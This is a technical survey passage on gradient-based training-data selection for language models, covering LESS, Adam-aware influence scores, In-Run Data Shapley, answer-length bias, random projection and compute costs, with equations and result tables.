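Applying the division to $g'$ instead of $g$ gives the same result, so a program can scale the validation gradient once and take its plain dot product with every candidate's gradient.

AdamW, the version of Adam in most common use for language models, adds weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, the estimate becomes

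$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta \, g' \cdot \Gamma(z, \theta_t) + \eta \lambda \, g' \cdot \theta_t$$

The last term doesn't contain $z$, so it changes every candidate's score by the same amount. Ren and colleagues show that the ranking therefore stays the same. This is true even if the decay applies to only some of the parameters.

### How much the Adam score helped in LESS

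The Adam score matches the optimizer used in fine-tuning, but its stored averages come from another run and may be inaccurate. Xia and colleagues therefore compared it with two simpler scores, the SGD score and one that replaces the Adam direction with the sign of each gradient entry.

The sign-only score has some theoretical support. At the first step, the corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$, so Adam moves each parameter up or down by the learning rate. Malladi and others proved that sign updates approximate Adam well early in training, and suggested that fine-tuning happens largely in this early phase. But taking signs discards the size of every entry, so A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1), and the two candidates tie.

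For this comparison, Xia and colleagues ran warmup training on the entire pool instead of their usual 5%, then selected the top 5% by each score.

| Selection by | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Sign-only score | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| SGD score | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Adam score | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

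The Adam score beats the SGD score by 0.8 points on average, while the SGD score beats random selection by 3.7. On TyDiQA, the SGD score leads by 0.2 points. Most of Adam's advantage comes from BBH, where its 1.9-point lead corresponds to about 17 of the 920 test questions.

These results are reported without standard deviations. In the main LESS experiments on the same benchmarks, the standard deviation across three seeds was between 0.5 and 0.7 points for Llama-2-7B. By that measure, the BBH difference is probably more than noise, but those on MMLU and TyDiQA could easily be noise.

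The checkpoint seems to matter more than the optimizer correction. When Xia and colleagues computed SGD scores from the original Llama-2-7B, without warmup training, the selected data gave an average of 46.2, about the same as random selection. Warmup training on the full pool raised the average to 49.7. Using Adam's moving averages in the scores added less than another point.

Ren and colleagues take the same averages as evidence that the Adam score is more faithful, while the SGD score keeps most of the practical benefit. The claim about practical benefit is fair, but the averages don't show that the Adam score is more faithful, because the comparison measured downstream performance rather than how accurately each score predicted the change in loss.

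Their own experiments also suggest that a score can be useful without Adam's averages. They derived a score under SGD that needs only quantities from a forward pass, used it to select 5% of the training examples for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then trained with AdamW. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an accuracy of 63.6% with their selection, 61.0% with a random one and 58.7% with LESS. For Llama 3.2-3B, the figures were 31.3%, 29.5% and 30.1%. LESS did worse than their score on both models even though it accounts for Adam, but the two scores differ in much more than their treatment of the optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Adam's averages.

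### In-Run Data Shapley for Adam

Comparing the scores with the change in loss from an Adam step tests their fidelity directly. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* for a method that scores examples during training.

In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's joint payoff among its members. Each member receives its marginal contribution, averaged over all the smaller groups it could have joined. Computing this directly for a dataset would require retraining the model on an enormous number of subsets. In-Run Data Shapley, which other researchers first developed for SGD, avoids retraining by treating each training step as a separate game in which the examples in the batch are the players and the payoff is the change in validation loss.

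Under the first-order approximation for SGD, an example contributes the same dot product no matter which other examples are in the batch. Its Shapley value for the step, which averages its contribution over groups of examples, is therefore just its influence score. Under Adam, the contribution depends on the rest of the batch through the denominator. Ding and colleagues remove this dependence by assuming a fixed optimizer state, so each example's value is the dot product of the validation gradient and the example's Adam direction.

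**The gradient-product trick.** Computing a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory. The SGD version avoids this with a shortcut for linear layers, the ghost dot product. For a single input vector, the gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of two short vectors: the input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$ that backpropagation delivers to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is then

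$$(\delta_i \cdot \delta_{\text{val}})\,(a_i \cdot a_{\text{val}})$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million, and the program never has to build either gradient.

Adam's denominator gets in the way because it contains the example's squared gradient. Ding and colleagues approximate it with a straight line. Let $A$ be the denominator computed from the stored averages and $C = (1-\beta_2)/(1-\beta_2^t)$. Then

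$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{1}{A} - \frac{C g^2}{2A^3}$$

They multiply this by the updated momentum, which produces terms in $g$, $g^2$ and $g^3$, and then drop the last two. Only a momentum term and a multiple of $g/A$ remain. This removes the correction for the example's own squared gradient, so within one step the ranking is the same as in frozen-state scoring.

The momentum term can distort comparisons between examples used at different steps, because it is the same for every example in a batch but differs between batches. Ding and colleagues include it in each example's value and add up the values over the run, so two examples with equally useful gradients can get different totals because training used them at different times. LESS avoids this problem by scoring every candidate at the same checkpoints.

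The shortcut slows training very little. Ding and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on one A100 in batches of 16.

| Method | Examples per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AdamW without scoring | 92.41 | 5,179.0 |
| Linearized scoring | 87.85 | 5,179.6 |
| Separate Adam update for each example | 25.58 | 12,965.0 |

The linearized method kept 95% of the normal training speed and used almost no extra memory when scoring examples the model was already training on. Scoring an unused pool still requires running the model on every candidate.

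**Fidelity.** Ding and colleagues report several correlations for SGD-based values that address different questions. All are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

| Correlation | What the experiment compares |
|---:|---|
| 0.058 | Shapley values estimated by retraining with SGD, and the same with Adam |
| 0.11 | Probably in-run scores from an SGD run and from a separate Adam run |
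| 0.74 | SGD scores and the true effects under Adam, according to the introduction; the matching experiment gives 0.84 |
| Above 0.99 | Adam-based scores and the measured effect of one Adam step |

The figure of 0.058 comes from retraining, not from gradient-based scores. It suggests that an example's value depends on the optimizer, but retraining estimates are noisy, and two sets from the same optimizer might not agree well either. Without comparing two such sets, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the change of optimizer.

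The abstract presents 0.11 as the correlation between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, but this value doesn't appear in the description of the experiments. The closest match is a plot of scores from two independent training runs, one with SGD and one with Adam. Those runs produce different models, so a low correlation between their scores doesn't show how well an SGD-based score works at a given Adam checkpoint.

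The test that does address this compared the scores, within a single run, with the change in validation loss after an explicit Adam step, without retraining. Adam-based scores correlated with that change at 0.999 and SGD-based scores at 0.84. Ding and colleagues call SGD-based scores ineffective, but a correlation of 0.84 is still useful and fits the small difference between the two scores in LESS. The 0.999 correlation shows that the first-order estimate is accurate for one Adam step, but not that the score predicts the final loss.

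That value also belongs to the full formula. The linearized version had a correlation of 0.98 with the full formula, but only 0.75 in a stress test on 50 examples during the first ten steps. The stored averages contain very little history at that point, so each new gradient has a large effect on the scaling.

Ding and colleagues also trained a small classifier, DistilBERT, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They removed the lowest-scoring examples from a training set of 5,000 and retrained. When they used Adam for both scoring and training, accuracy was higher than with random removal by 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points after removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the data. The 0.4-point difference amounts to three of the 872 validation examples.

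With SGD for both scoring and training, the corresponding gains were 2.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points. The SGD models were less accurate overall, but selection helped them more. Because the scoring method and the training optimizer changed together, the experiment can't show whether Adam scores are better than SGD scores for a model trained with Adam.

The strongest evidence for the Adam version comes from a search task. The researchers paraphrased a training passage and checked how highly each method ranked the original among about 1,000 passages. The average rank was 6.6 for Adam-based scores and 150 for SGD-based scores. With heavier paraphrasing, the averages were 97 for Adam and 193 for SGD. Adam's scaling evidently changed which passages scored highly, but finding the source of a paraphrase is a different task from finding the examples that lower the loss most.

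### Score spread and other optimizers

Ding and colleagues argue that scores should match the optimizer. Fan and colleagues tested this with five optimizers and found that the score that matched the optimizer was not always the best. At each pretraining step, they drew twice as many text sequences as they needed, scored them all, and trained on about half, favoring those with high scores. Their score also subtracts a penalty for similarity to sequences already chosen for the batch.

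Selecting candidates by their predicted fall in loss can beat random selection only if those predictions differ. If the predictions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best half averages about 0.8$\sigma$ above the mean. For a mean predicted fall of 1, selecting the best half raises the expected fall to 1.4 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only to 1.04 when it is 0.05.

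A wider spread of scores helps only if it reflects real differences in usefulness, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling every score doubles the spread without improving the ranking. This weakens their proof that AdamW scores spread more widely than SGD scores. The proof assumes that both use the same learning rate and that past gradients are small on the parameters that matter. AdamW then divides by small numbers, which makes all the scores larger, but a larger learning rate for SGD would do the same.

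Fan and colleagues' argument about Lion is more convincing. Lion adds the momentum and the new gradient, with default weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and keeps only the sign of each entry. A candidate can flip the sign of an entry only if its gradient there opposes the momentum and is more than nine times as large. With the stored momentum of (2, 0.2) from the earlier example, A and B both give the update (1, 1), and both score 2. Fan and colleagues prove that when momentum dominates in this way, the variance of the scores shrinks exponentially.

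Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. Its ideal update removes differences in how much the momentum matrix stretches space in different directions. If the momentum is a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the update has 1 and 1. A candidate that changes the 3 to 3.5 and the 1 to 1.2 leaves the update unchanged. Two candidates whose gradients differ only in this kind of stretching therefore get the same first-order score, however large the difference.

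Fan and colleagues pretrained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters. The next table shows the reduction in loss on five target tasks compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. AdEMAMix is a variant of Adam that adds a second, slower momentum average. Sophia divides the momentum by an estimate of curvature instead of the size of past gradients. D-Muon is a variant of Muon that trains some of the parameters with AdamW.

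| Optimizer for training and scoring | Reduction, 124M model | Reduction, 720M model |
|---|---:|---:|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

The large gains for AdamW and the small ones for Lion agree with the theory. Sophia fits less well, since the theory predicts the same kind of advantage over SGD for Sophia as for AdamW. All the gains depend on counting only the tokens used for training. Selection reads twice as many tokens and runs a forward and backward pass on each. When Fan and colleagues matched the number of tokens read, ordinary training had a lower loss than training with selection for all five optimizers.

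They then varied the optimizer used for scoring separately from the one used for training. When AdamW did the training, AdamW scores worked best, while Sophia and Lion scores gave little or no improvement over training without selection. When D-Muon did the training, AdamW scores again worked best, by a clear margin, and even plain SGD scores beat Muon scores. Fan and colleagues infer that a good rule for updating a model may not rank data well. Muon evens out the update, which can help training but discards differences between candidates. AdamW scoring keeps the size of each gradient entry and gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are usually small.

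The experiments support that explanation only weakly, because the Lion and Muon scores they used were not the ones in the proofs. For Lion, the researchers multiplied each entry of the candidate's gradient by the sign of the momentum. This preserves the spread of SGD scores but can rank candidates wrongly. Suppose the validation gradient, a candidate's gradient and the momentum are all (−1, 1). The dot product of the two gradients is 2, but multiplying the candidate's gradient by the signs of the momentum turns it into (1, 1), so the substitute score is −1 + 1 = 0.

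AdamW scoring beat an approximation of Muon scoring in experiments with one random seed per run. The approximation used a rescaling that takes less compute than the ideal update but keeps the differences in stretching that the ideal update would remove. The loss of information that the theorem describes therefore can't explain the approximation's poor results, and an exact Muon score might have done better or worse.

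## Answer length and gradient size

LESS ranks candidates by the cosine of the angle between each candidate's Adam direction and the validation gradient, not by the predicted fall in loss. The cosine ignores the size of both vectors. Xia and colleagues chose it because short answers tend to have larger gradients than long ones, so ranking by the raw dot product mostly selects short answers.

### Why short answers have larger gradients

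Because an example's loss is an average over its answer tokens, its gradient is the average of the token gradients. Suppose each token's gradient is a signal $s$, shared by the whole answer, plus random noise that is independent from token to token and has an average squared size of $\sigma^2$. Averaging over $L$ tokens leaves the signal alone but cancels much of the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2 = \lVert s \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

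Xia and colleagues sketch this model but doubt its main assumption, that the noise in different tokens is independent, because tokens in the same answer are related in meaning. If the noise of any two tokens has a correlation of $\rho$, the last term becomes $\sigma^2\,(1 + (L-1)\rho)/L$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ however long the answer is. The next table shows the typical gradient size for a signal of size 1 and $\sigma^2 = 100$.

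| Answer length (tokens) | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the difference between 100 and 1,000 tokens, but very short answers still stand out.

Xia and colleagues found that both the gradient and the Adam update got smaller as answers got longer. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, found the same negative correlation on four datasets, at checkpoints throughout a two-epoch run of Llama-2-7B.

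Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Short answers also tend to have higher average losses, and large losses tend to produce large gradients. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the loss of individual tokens in Dolly and found that the first token and the end marker of a short answer were unusually hard to predict. The first token is hard because the style of the answer isn't yet clear, and the end marker is hard because the model has learned to produce longer answers. If those two tokens each have a loss of 6 and all the others have a loss of 1, a 4-token answer averages 3.5 and a 100-token answer averages 1.1. In the actual data, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while those of 40 tokens or more were mostly between 1 and 4.

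### How gradient size affects the ranking

In the noise model, an example's dot product with the validation gradient is

$$g' \cdot g = g' \cdot s + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} g' \cdot n_j$$

where $n_j$ is the noise of token $j$. The average score doesn't depend on answer length, because the noise averages out to zero. But if the noise is independent, its contribution has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so an answer four times as long has half the spread.

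That is enough for short answers to make up most of a small selection. Suppose half the answers in a pool have 25 tokens and half have 100, all with equally useful signals and normally distributed noise. About 96% of the top 5% will be 25-token answers. If the signals also vary, with the same spread as the noise in the longer answers, the figure is still about 85%. Short answers will also dominate the bottom of the ranking, but this won't be visible to someone who looks only at the top.

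The dot product can still be accurate for a single update. The noise in the model is part of the example's true gradient, and a step on a short answer does move the parameters further. Xia and colleagues therefore say that the influence formula has not failed here. But someone selecting data wants more than one good step on a few validation examples, and some of the agreement with the validation gradient is luck that may not carry over to the test questions. Xia and colleagues also suggest that a model trained only on short answers won't learn to write long ones.

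The bias also depends on how the training program averages the loss. If it averages over all tokens in a batch instead of giving each example equal weight, a 100-token answer counts four times as much as a 25-token one. The influence score that matches this loss is proportional to the sum of the token scores, so its spread grows with length instead of shrinking. Pretraining mostly avoids the issue because its sequences are usually the same length.

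### The test of normalization in LESS

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of their pool twice, once with raw dot products and once with cosine scores, then trained Llama-2-7B on each selection. Lengths are the average number of tokens per selected example.

| Selection by | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, TyDiQA | Accuracy, BBH | Length, MMLU | Length, TyDiQA | Length, BBH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
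| Random choice | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 105.4 | 105.4 | 105.4 |
| Dot product | 47.3 | 52.3 | 37.4 | 11.3 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Cosine score | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 15.1 | 44.4 | 101.2 |

Averaged over the three targets, the dot product scored 45.7, slightly below random selection at 46.0, while the cosine score reached 49.3. Without normalization, then, LESS would have had no overall advantage over choosing at random. (The figure of 105.4 is a little odd. The dataset averages imply about 80 answer tokens per example for the whole pool, so the researchers may have counted length differently here.)

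Short examples also contain less text to learn from. The examples chosen by dot product for MMLU have about a ninth as many tokens as the same number of random examples.

But length alone can't explain the results. On MMLU, the examples selected by cosine score were only four tokens longer on average than those selected by dot product, yet accuracy was 2.9 points higher, so the cosine score must have selected better short examples. For BBH, whose worked answers include step-by-step reasoning, it selected examples about as long as the random ones. The cosine score seems to adapt to the target instead of simply favoring longer answers.

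Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored examples by how much training on them would weaken a model's safety. Each score was the dot product between an example's update and a direction in parameter space associated with harmful behavior, minus the same quantity for a safe direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, from the highest-scoring to the lowest. Without normalization, answers in the top group averaged just 12 tokens, and the scores did not rank the groups correctly by harm. Normalizing the update of each weight matrix separately gave the correct order. Ranking by length itself also worked badly. The model trained on the group with the shortest answers complied with only 1.82% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five. This is good evidence that gradient size can mislead, although the study measured safety and not validation loss.

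### What a cosine score gives up

A cosine score estimates the change in loss, up to a constant factor, only if the optimizer takes a step of the same size for every example, and in ordinary fine-tuning it doesn't.

The cosine score ignores gradient size. For example, candidates A and B, with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 1), both have a cosine of 0.707 with the validation gradient of (1, 1), although a small SGD step on A lowers the validation loss about four times as much as a step on B. The score also can't distinguish between two reasons A's gradient might be large. If it is large only because A's answer is short, ignoring its size may be wise. If it is large because the model has a lot to learn from A, ignoring its size discards useful information.

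With Adam, normalizing can reverse a ranking. For example, if the earlier RMS gradients are still (4, 0.5) and the scaling is still frozen, but the stored momentum is (2, 0.5) with a decay of 0.9, then A's Adam direction is (0.55, 0.9) and B's is (0.45, 1.1).

| Candidate | Adam dot product | Cosine |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1.45 | 0.972 |
| B | 1.55 | 0.922 |

B scores higher on the dot product, while A scores higher on the cosine. B's update is larger and lowers the loss more, but it is less aligned with the validation gradient. This reversal depends on the momentum, since B would have ranked first on both measures with the previous section's value of (2, 0.2).

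The Adam version of the cosine score also doesn't fully remove the effect of gradient size, because LESS normalizes after adding the momentum. A candidate with ten times B's gradient has an Adam direction of (0.45, 2.9). Its dot product is 3.35, more than twice B's, but its cosine is lower than B's, at 0.807. Candidates with tiny gradients all get directions close to the momentum, so their scores are similar.

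Normalization also changes how much each checkpoint counts. In TracIn, late checkpoints added little because the gradients had become very small. A cosine score does not depend on gradient size, so a late checkpoint counts as much as an early one, apart from differences in learning rate.

Despite these drawbacks, cosine scores are still common. Nikdan and colleagues use them to counter length bias. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains an encoder to imitate gradient-based rankings, uses the cosine between LoRA gradients for the same reason LESS does, to keep examples with large gradients from dominating.

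*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) deals with length more directly. It scores examples by the difference in token losses between two models, and before selecting, it sorts the pool by length into ten bins with equal numbers of examples. If every bin supplies the same share of the selection, the selected examples will have roughly the same distribution of lengths as the pool. This keeps short answers from dominating the selection, even for a task like MMLU, where training mostly on short answers may be better.

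### Length and answer format after normalization

The cosine selections for MMLU averaged only 15 tokens, although noise alone should make cosine scores favor long answers. In the independent-noise example, a signal pointing exactly along the validation gradient would give a typical cosine of about 0.1 for a 1-token answer and 0.7 for a 100-token answer, because the longer answer's gradient contains less noise.

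Answer format offers a better explanation. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared gradients across datasets and found high cosine similarity between datasets with the same answer format, and almost none between datasets with different formats. This was true across model sizes and families. Two different benchmarks with the same format even had more similar gradients than two formats of the same benchmark. The paper then examined the data that Xia and colleagues had released:

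| Target | Answer format that LESS favored | Share of selection relative to share of pool |
|---|---|---:|
| MMLU | Single letters | 3.7 times |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 times |
| TyDiQA | Short answers | 1.9 times |

In each case, LESS favored examples whose answers had the same format as the target's. This complicates Xia and colleagues' view that their method selects examples by the kind of reasoning a task needs rather than by surface features. Their main illustration is a validation question in Bengali about when Bengal was divided. Methods based on word overlap or hidden representations selected unrelated tasks in Bengali, while LESS selected an English question about the year researchers demonstrated a quantum computer. The two questions share a type of reasoning, but their answers, "1905" and "1998", also share a format.

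Training on examples answered with a letter may help a model that will be given multiple-choice questions, so favoring the right format isn't necessarily a mistake. But an example may score highly only because of its format, and the model may learn little else from it.

In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether answer length still affected cosine scores computed with Llama-3-8B. They scored a pool of reasoning, math and coding data against seven target tasks. Tasks with shorter validation answers tended to receive higher average scores (the correlation between length and score was −0.769). MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest average score, but at all three budgets, training on the selected data gave an MMLU accuracy within half a point of that from training on randomly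 selected data.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers six of the seven tasks and leaves out IFEval, which didn't fit the pattern. With six points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Across individual validation examples, it was −0.083. The correlation also concerns the length of validation answers, whereas the original problem was the length of candidates. Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging token gradients may bias their direction as well as their size. That is plausible, but differences in format could produce the same pattern.

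### Scoring tokens instead of examples

Averaging also hides differences within an answer. An example's dot product is the average of its tokens' dot products, so if four tokens score 10, −2, −2 and −2, the example scores 1. The predicted fall in loss would be ten times as large if the model trained on the first token alone. Xia and colleagues regard selecting tokens as more faithful, but in 2024 they considered it to require too much computation. Their pool has roughly 22 million answer tokens, and each would need its own gradient.

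Later methods have made this more practical. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) splits a document's gradient into token gradients to find toxic passages in training data, and reduced the running time to 7.5 hours by scoring with Pythia-160M, a very small model. Ordinary words and punctuation often appeared in high-scoring documents despite being unrelated to toxicity, so *IF-GUIDE* corrects for them by subtracting the average gradient of non-toxic queries from that of toxic ones. *AlphaToken* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning by estimating each answer token's effect on a validation loss that covers both the new task and the abilities the model should keep. It then masks low-value tokens so that they contribute no gradient.

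*Token Cleaning* (2025) avoids computing token gradients by comparing each token's loss under two models, one of which it assumes to be better. A token scores highly if its loss is much lower under that model than under the other. This takes far less computation, but it measures how much the token's own loss improved rather than how much training on the token would improve performance on a validation set.

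*TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses no gradients. It compares each token's hidden representation with those in the validation examples, gives more weight to tokens that stand out in the model's attention, and combines the results into one score per example. When each method selected 5% of the LESS pool for GSM8K, TRIM's examples averaged 446 tokens and led to 29.5% accuracy, while LESS's averaged 323 tokens and led to 20.7%. Nagaraj and colleagues attribute LESS's shorter selections to length bias, but 323 tokens is short only compared with TRIM's average. On MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, the two methods' average accuracies were 0.3 points apart. Longer examples may have contributed to the large gain on GSM8K, but the methods differ in too many other ways to tell.

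The problem of judging items one at a time also applies to token scores. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) measured the influence of individual prompt tokens and compared it with the effect of changing several together. The rank correlation was 0.795 for changes to two tokens and 0.481 for changes to 32. Answer tokens may behave differently, but a method that masks most of an answer uses individual scores to make a large joint change.

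## Computing scores for a large pool

LESS compares each of 270,679 candidates with the validation set at four checkpoints, which requires more than a million Adam directions. Each direction has 135 million entries, so saving them all in 16-bit precision would take about 292 TB. LESS compresses each direction to 8,192 numbers, which reduces the total to 17.7 GB. Computing time is harder to reduce because LESS has to compute each full gradient before compressing it.

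### The LESS procedure

Xia and colleagues score a pool and train on the result as follows:

1. Train LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. After each epoch, save the parameters and Adam's two running averages.
2. At each of the four checkpoints, run every candidate forward and backward through the model to get its gradient with respect to the LoRA matrices.
3. Combine that gradient with the saved averages to get the candidate's Adam direction, without updating the model.
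4. Compress the direction to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, and save the result in the gradient store.
5. Compute the validation gradients at the same four checkpoints, without Adam's scaling, and compress them with the same projection.
6. At each checkpoint, take the cosine between the candidate's vector and the validation vector and multiply it by that epoch's average learning rate. Add up the four results.
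7. Train the final model on the highest-scoring 5%.

The first four steps don't use the validation set, so a team with a new target task can reuse the gradient store and start from step 5. That step involves at most a few hundred validation examples, and comparing them with the whole store takes less than a minute.

### Why random projection works

To produce one of the 8,192 numbers, the program gives each of the 135 million entries a random sign and adds them all up. Let $r$ be the list of signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the program applies the same signs to two vectors $x$ and $y$, the product of the two results is

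$$(r \cdot x)(r \cdot y) = \sum_i x_i y_i + \sum_{i \neq j} r_i r_j \, x_i y_j$$

The first sum is the dot product of $x$ and $y$, because the square of any sign is 1. In the second sum, each pair of signs is as likely to multiply to −1 as to +1, so the terms average to zero. An estimate from one list of signs is therefore correct on average but very noisy, and averaging over 8,192 lists removes most of the noise.

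In the two-parameter model, the validation gradient is (1, 1) and candidate A's gradient is (4, 0). With the signs (+, +), they project to 2 and 4, so their product is 8. With (+, −), they project to 0 and 4, so their product is 0. The other two sign combinations give the same two products, so the average is 4, which is the true dot product. For candidate B, with gradient (0, 1), the products are 2 and 0, and their average is again the true dot product, 1.

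With $d$ numbers per vector, the typical error in a cosine close to zero is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 for 8,192 numbers. This error doesn't depend on the original number of parameters, so vectors of 135 billion entries would need no more numbers than vectors of 135 million. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) shows that a $d$ proportional to $\log n / \varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep all the distances among $n$ vectors accurate to within a fraction $\varepsilon$. Doubling the pool therefore barely changes the required $d$, but halving the allowed error quadruples it.

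An error of 0.011 can still change which candidates are selected. Two candidates whose cosines differ by 0.005 could easily swap ranks, unless their gradients are nearly identical, in which case the projection distorts both in nearly the same way.

The projection also adds computation. The full table of signs would have about 1.1 trillion entries, so the software generates it in pieces and never stores it. Projecting each candidate takes about that many additions at each checkpoint, roughly a quarter of the arithmetic needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model forward and backward on an example of average length.

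LESS applies Adam's scaling before the projection because the scaling differs for each parameter and the projection mixes parameters together. Ignoring momentum, suppose the stored RMS gradients are (4, 0.5) and the projection adds the two coordinates with signs (+, +). The gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4) then both project to 4. Dividing them by the RMS gradients first gives (1, 0) and (0, 8), which project to 1 and 8, so the scaled projection can't be recovered from the unscaled one alone.

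Frozen-state scoring by dot product can avoid this by applying the scaling to the validation gradient instead, before projecting it. This isn't enough for a cosine score, which also requires the length of each candidate's Adam direction.

### What warmup, checkpoints and projection size contribute

Xia and colleagues varied the amount of warmup training and selected 5% of the pool each time. Random selection averaged 46.0 on the same three benchmarks.

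| Model used for scoring | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B, no warmup | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no warmup | 47.9 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 46.2 |
| Warmup on 5% of the pool | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| Warmup on 25% | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Warmup on 100% | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

Without warmup, the scores were almost useless, even when they came from the chat version of the model, which had already been instruction-tuned on other data. But the first two rows also differ from the rest in two other ways. Meta released these models without their Adam averages, so Xia and colleagues had to use SGD scores. Each released model is also a single checkpoint, while the warmup runs produced four.

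The switch to SGD scores probably explains less than one point of the 3.1-point gap between no warmup and the default, since SGD scores were only 0.8 points behind Adam scores after warmup on the full pool. The number of checkpoints matters more. With warmup on 5% of the pool, selection averaged 47.8 with one checkpoint and 49.3 with four, so having more checkpoints could explain about half of the gap.

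Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change a lot early in instruction tuning and much less later. Consistent with this, increasing warmup from 5% to 25% of the pool takes five times as much training but adds only 0.6 points. Warmup on the full pool is useful as a test, but it saves no computation because it takes as much as training on everything.

The test of projection size also used warmup on the full pool, with one random seed. The error column below uses the $1/\sqrt{d}$ formula.

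| Numbers per vector | Size of store (GB) | Typical error in a cosine | Average accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,024 | 2.2 | 0.031 | 48.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.4 | 0.022 | 48.8 |
| 4,096 | 8.9 | 0.016 | 49.2 |
| 8,192 | 17.7 | 0.011 | 49.7 |

Accuracy rises steadily, but each step is too small to trust on its own. The last row has the same nominal settings as the 100% warmup row in the previous table, yet their averages are 49.7 and 50.5, a difference of 0.8 that exceeds the gain from any doubling. Even the smallest projection beat random selection by more than two points, so a team short of disk space could use a much smaller store and keep most of the benefit.

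### The cost of one selection

A pass, meaning one run forward and backward on every example in the pool, is a convenient unit of compute. Warmup and final training each cover 5% of the pool four times, or 0.2 passes. Scoring takes one pass per checkpoint.

| Stage | Passes over the pool | A100 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warmup training | 0.2 | 6 |
| Scoring | 4 | 48 |
| Final training | 0.2 | about 6 |
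| LESS in total | 4.4 | about 60 |
| Training on the whole pool | 4 | about 120 |

LESS takes slightly more computation than training on everything when measured in passes, but half as much when measured in hours. The 6 hours for warmup come from *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, and the last two training times are extrapolated from that figure. By these figures, a training pass took 30 hours and a scoring pass took 12, even though scoring does the same work on each example and then adds the projection. The training software may have used the GPU less efficiently, so the number of passes is probably the better guide for another team's setup.

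LESS is therefore unlikely to save much computation for a team that wants one model for one task. The team would use it to get a better model. Training on a random 5% instead takes only 0.2 passes. Comparing embeddings also takes far less computation than computing gradients, and a later section covers how well it works.

LESS takes fewer passes than training on everything if the team needs several training runs, for example to try different settings or base models. With $M$ final runs, LESS takes $4.2 + 0.2M$ passes and training on everything takes $4M$. For two runs that is 4.6 passes against 8, and for ten it is 6.2 against 40. Reuse for new target tasks saves passes only if the team would otherwise have trained a separate model for each task, because a single model trained on the whole pool could serve all of them.

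Scoring with a smaller model also reduces the computation. If one of its passes takes $c$ times the computation of a pass with the final model, the total is $4.2c + 0.2$. When a 7-billion-parameter model scores examples for a 70-billion-parameter model, $c$ is about 0.1 and the total is about 0.6 passes, compared with 4 for training the large model on the whole pool.

### Scoring with a smaller model

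A ranking from one model is useful for another if the dot products between examples' gradients are similar in both. Xia and colleagues tested this by using Llama-2-7B to select data for two other models. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model trained | Random 5% | Scored by Llama-2-7B | Scored by the model itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

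The borrowed scores worked as well as the models' own. For Llama-2-13B, they also reduced the total to about 2.5 passes. Their small overall advantage for Llama-2-13B came from MMLU and TyDiQA, while the model's own scores did slightly better on BBH.

Much smaller scoring models gave mixed results. Pythia is a family of models of many sizes trained on the same data. Xia and colleagues used three of them to select data for TyDiQA, with one seed.

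| Model trained | Random 5% | Scored by Pythia-14M | Scored by Pythia-410M | Scored by Pythia-1B | Whole pool |
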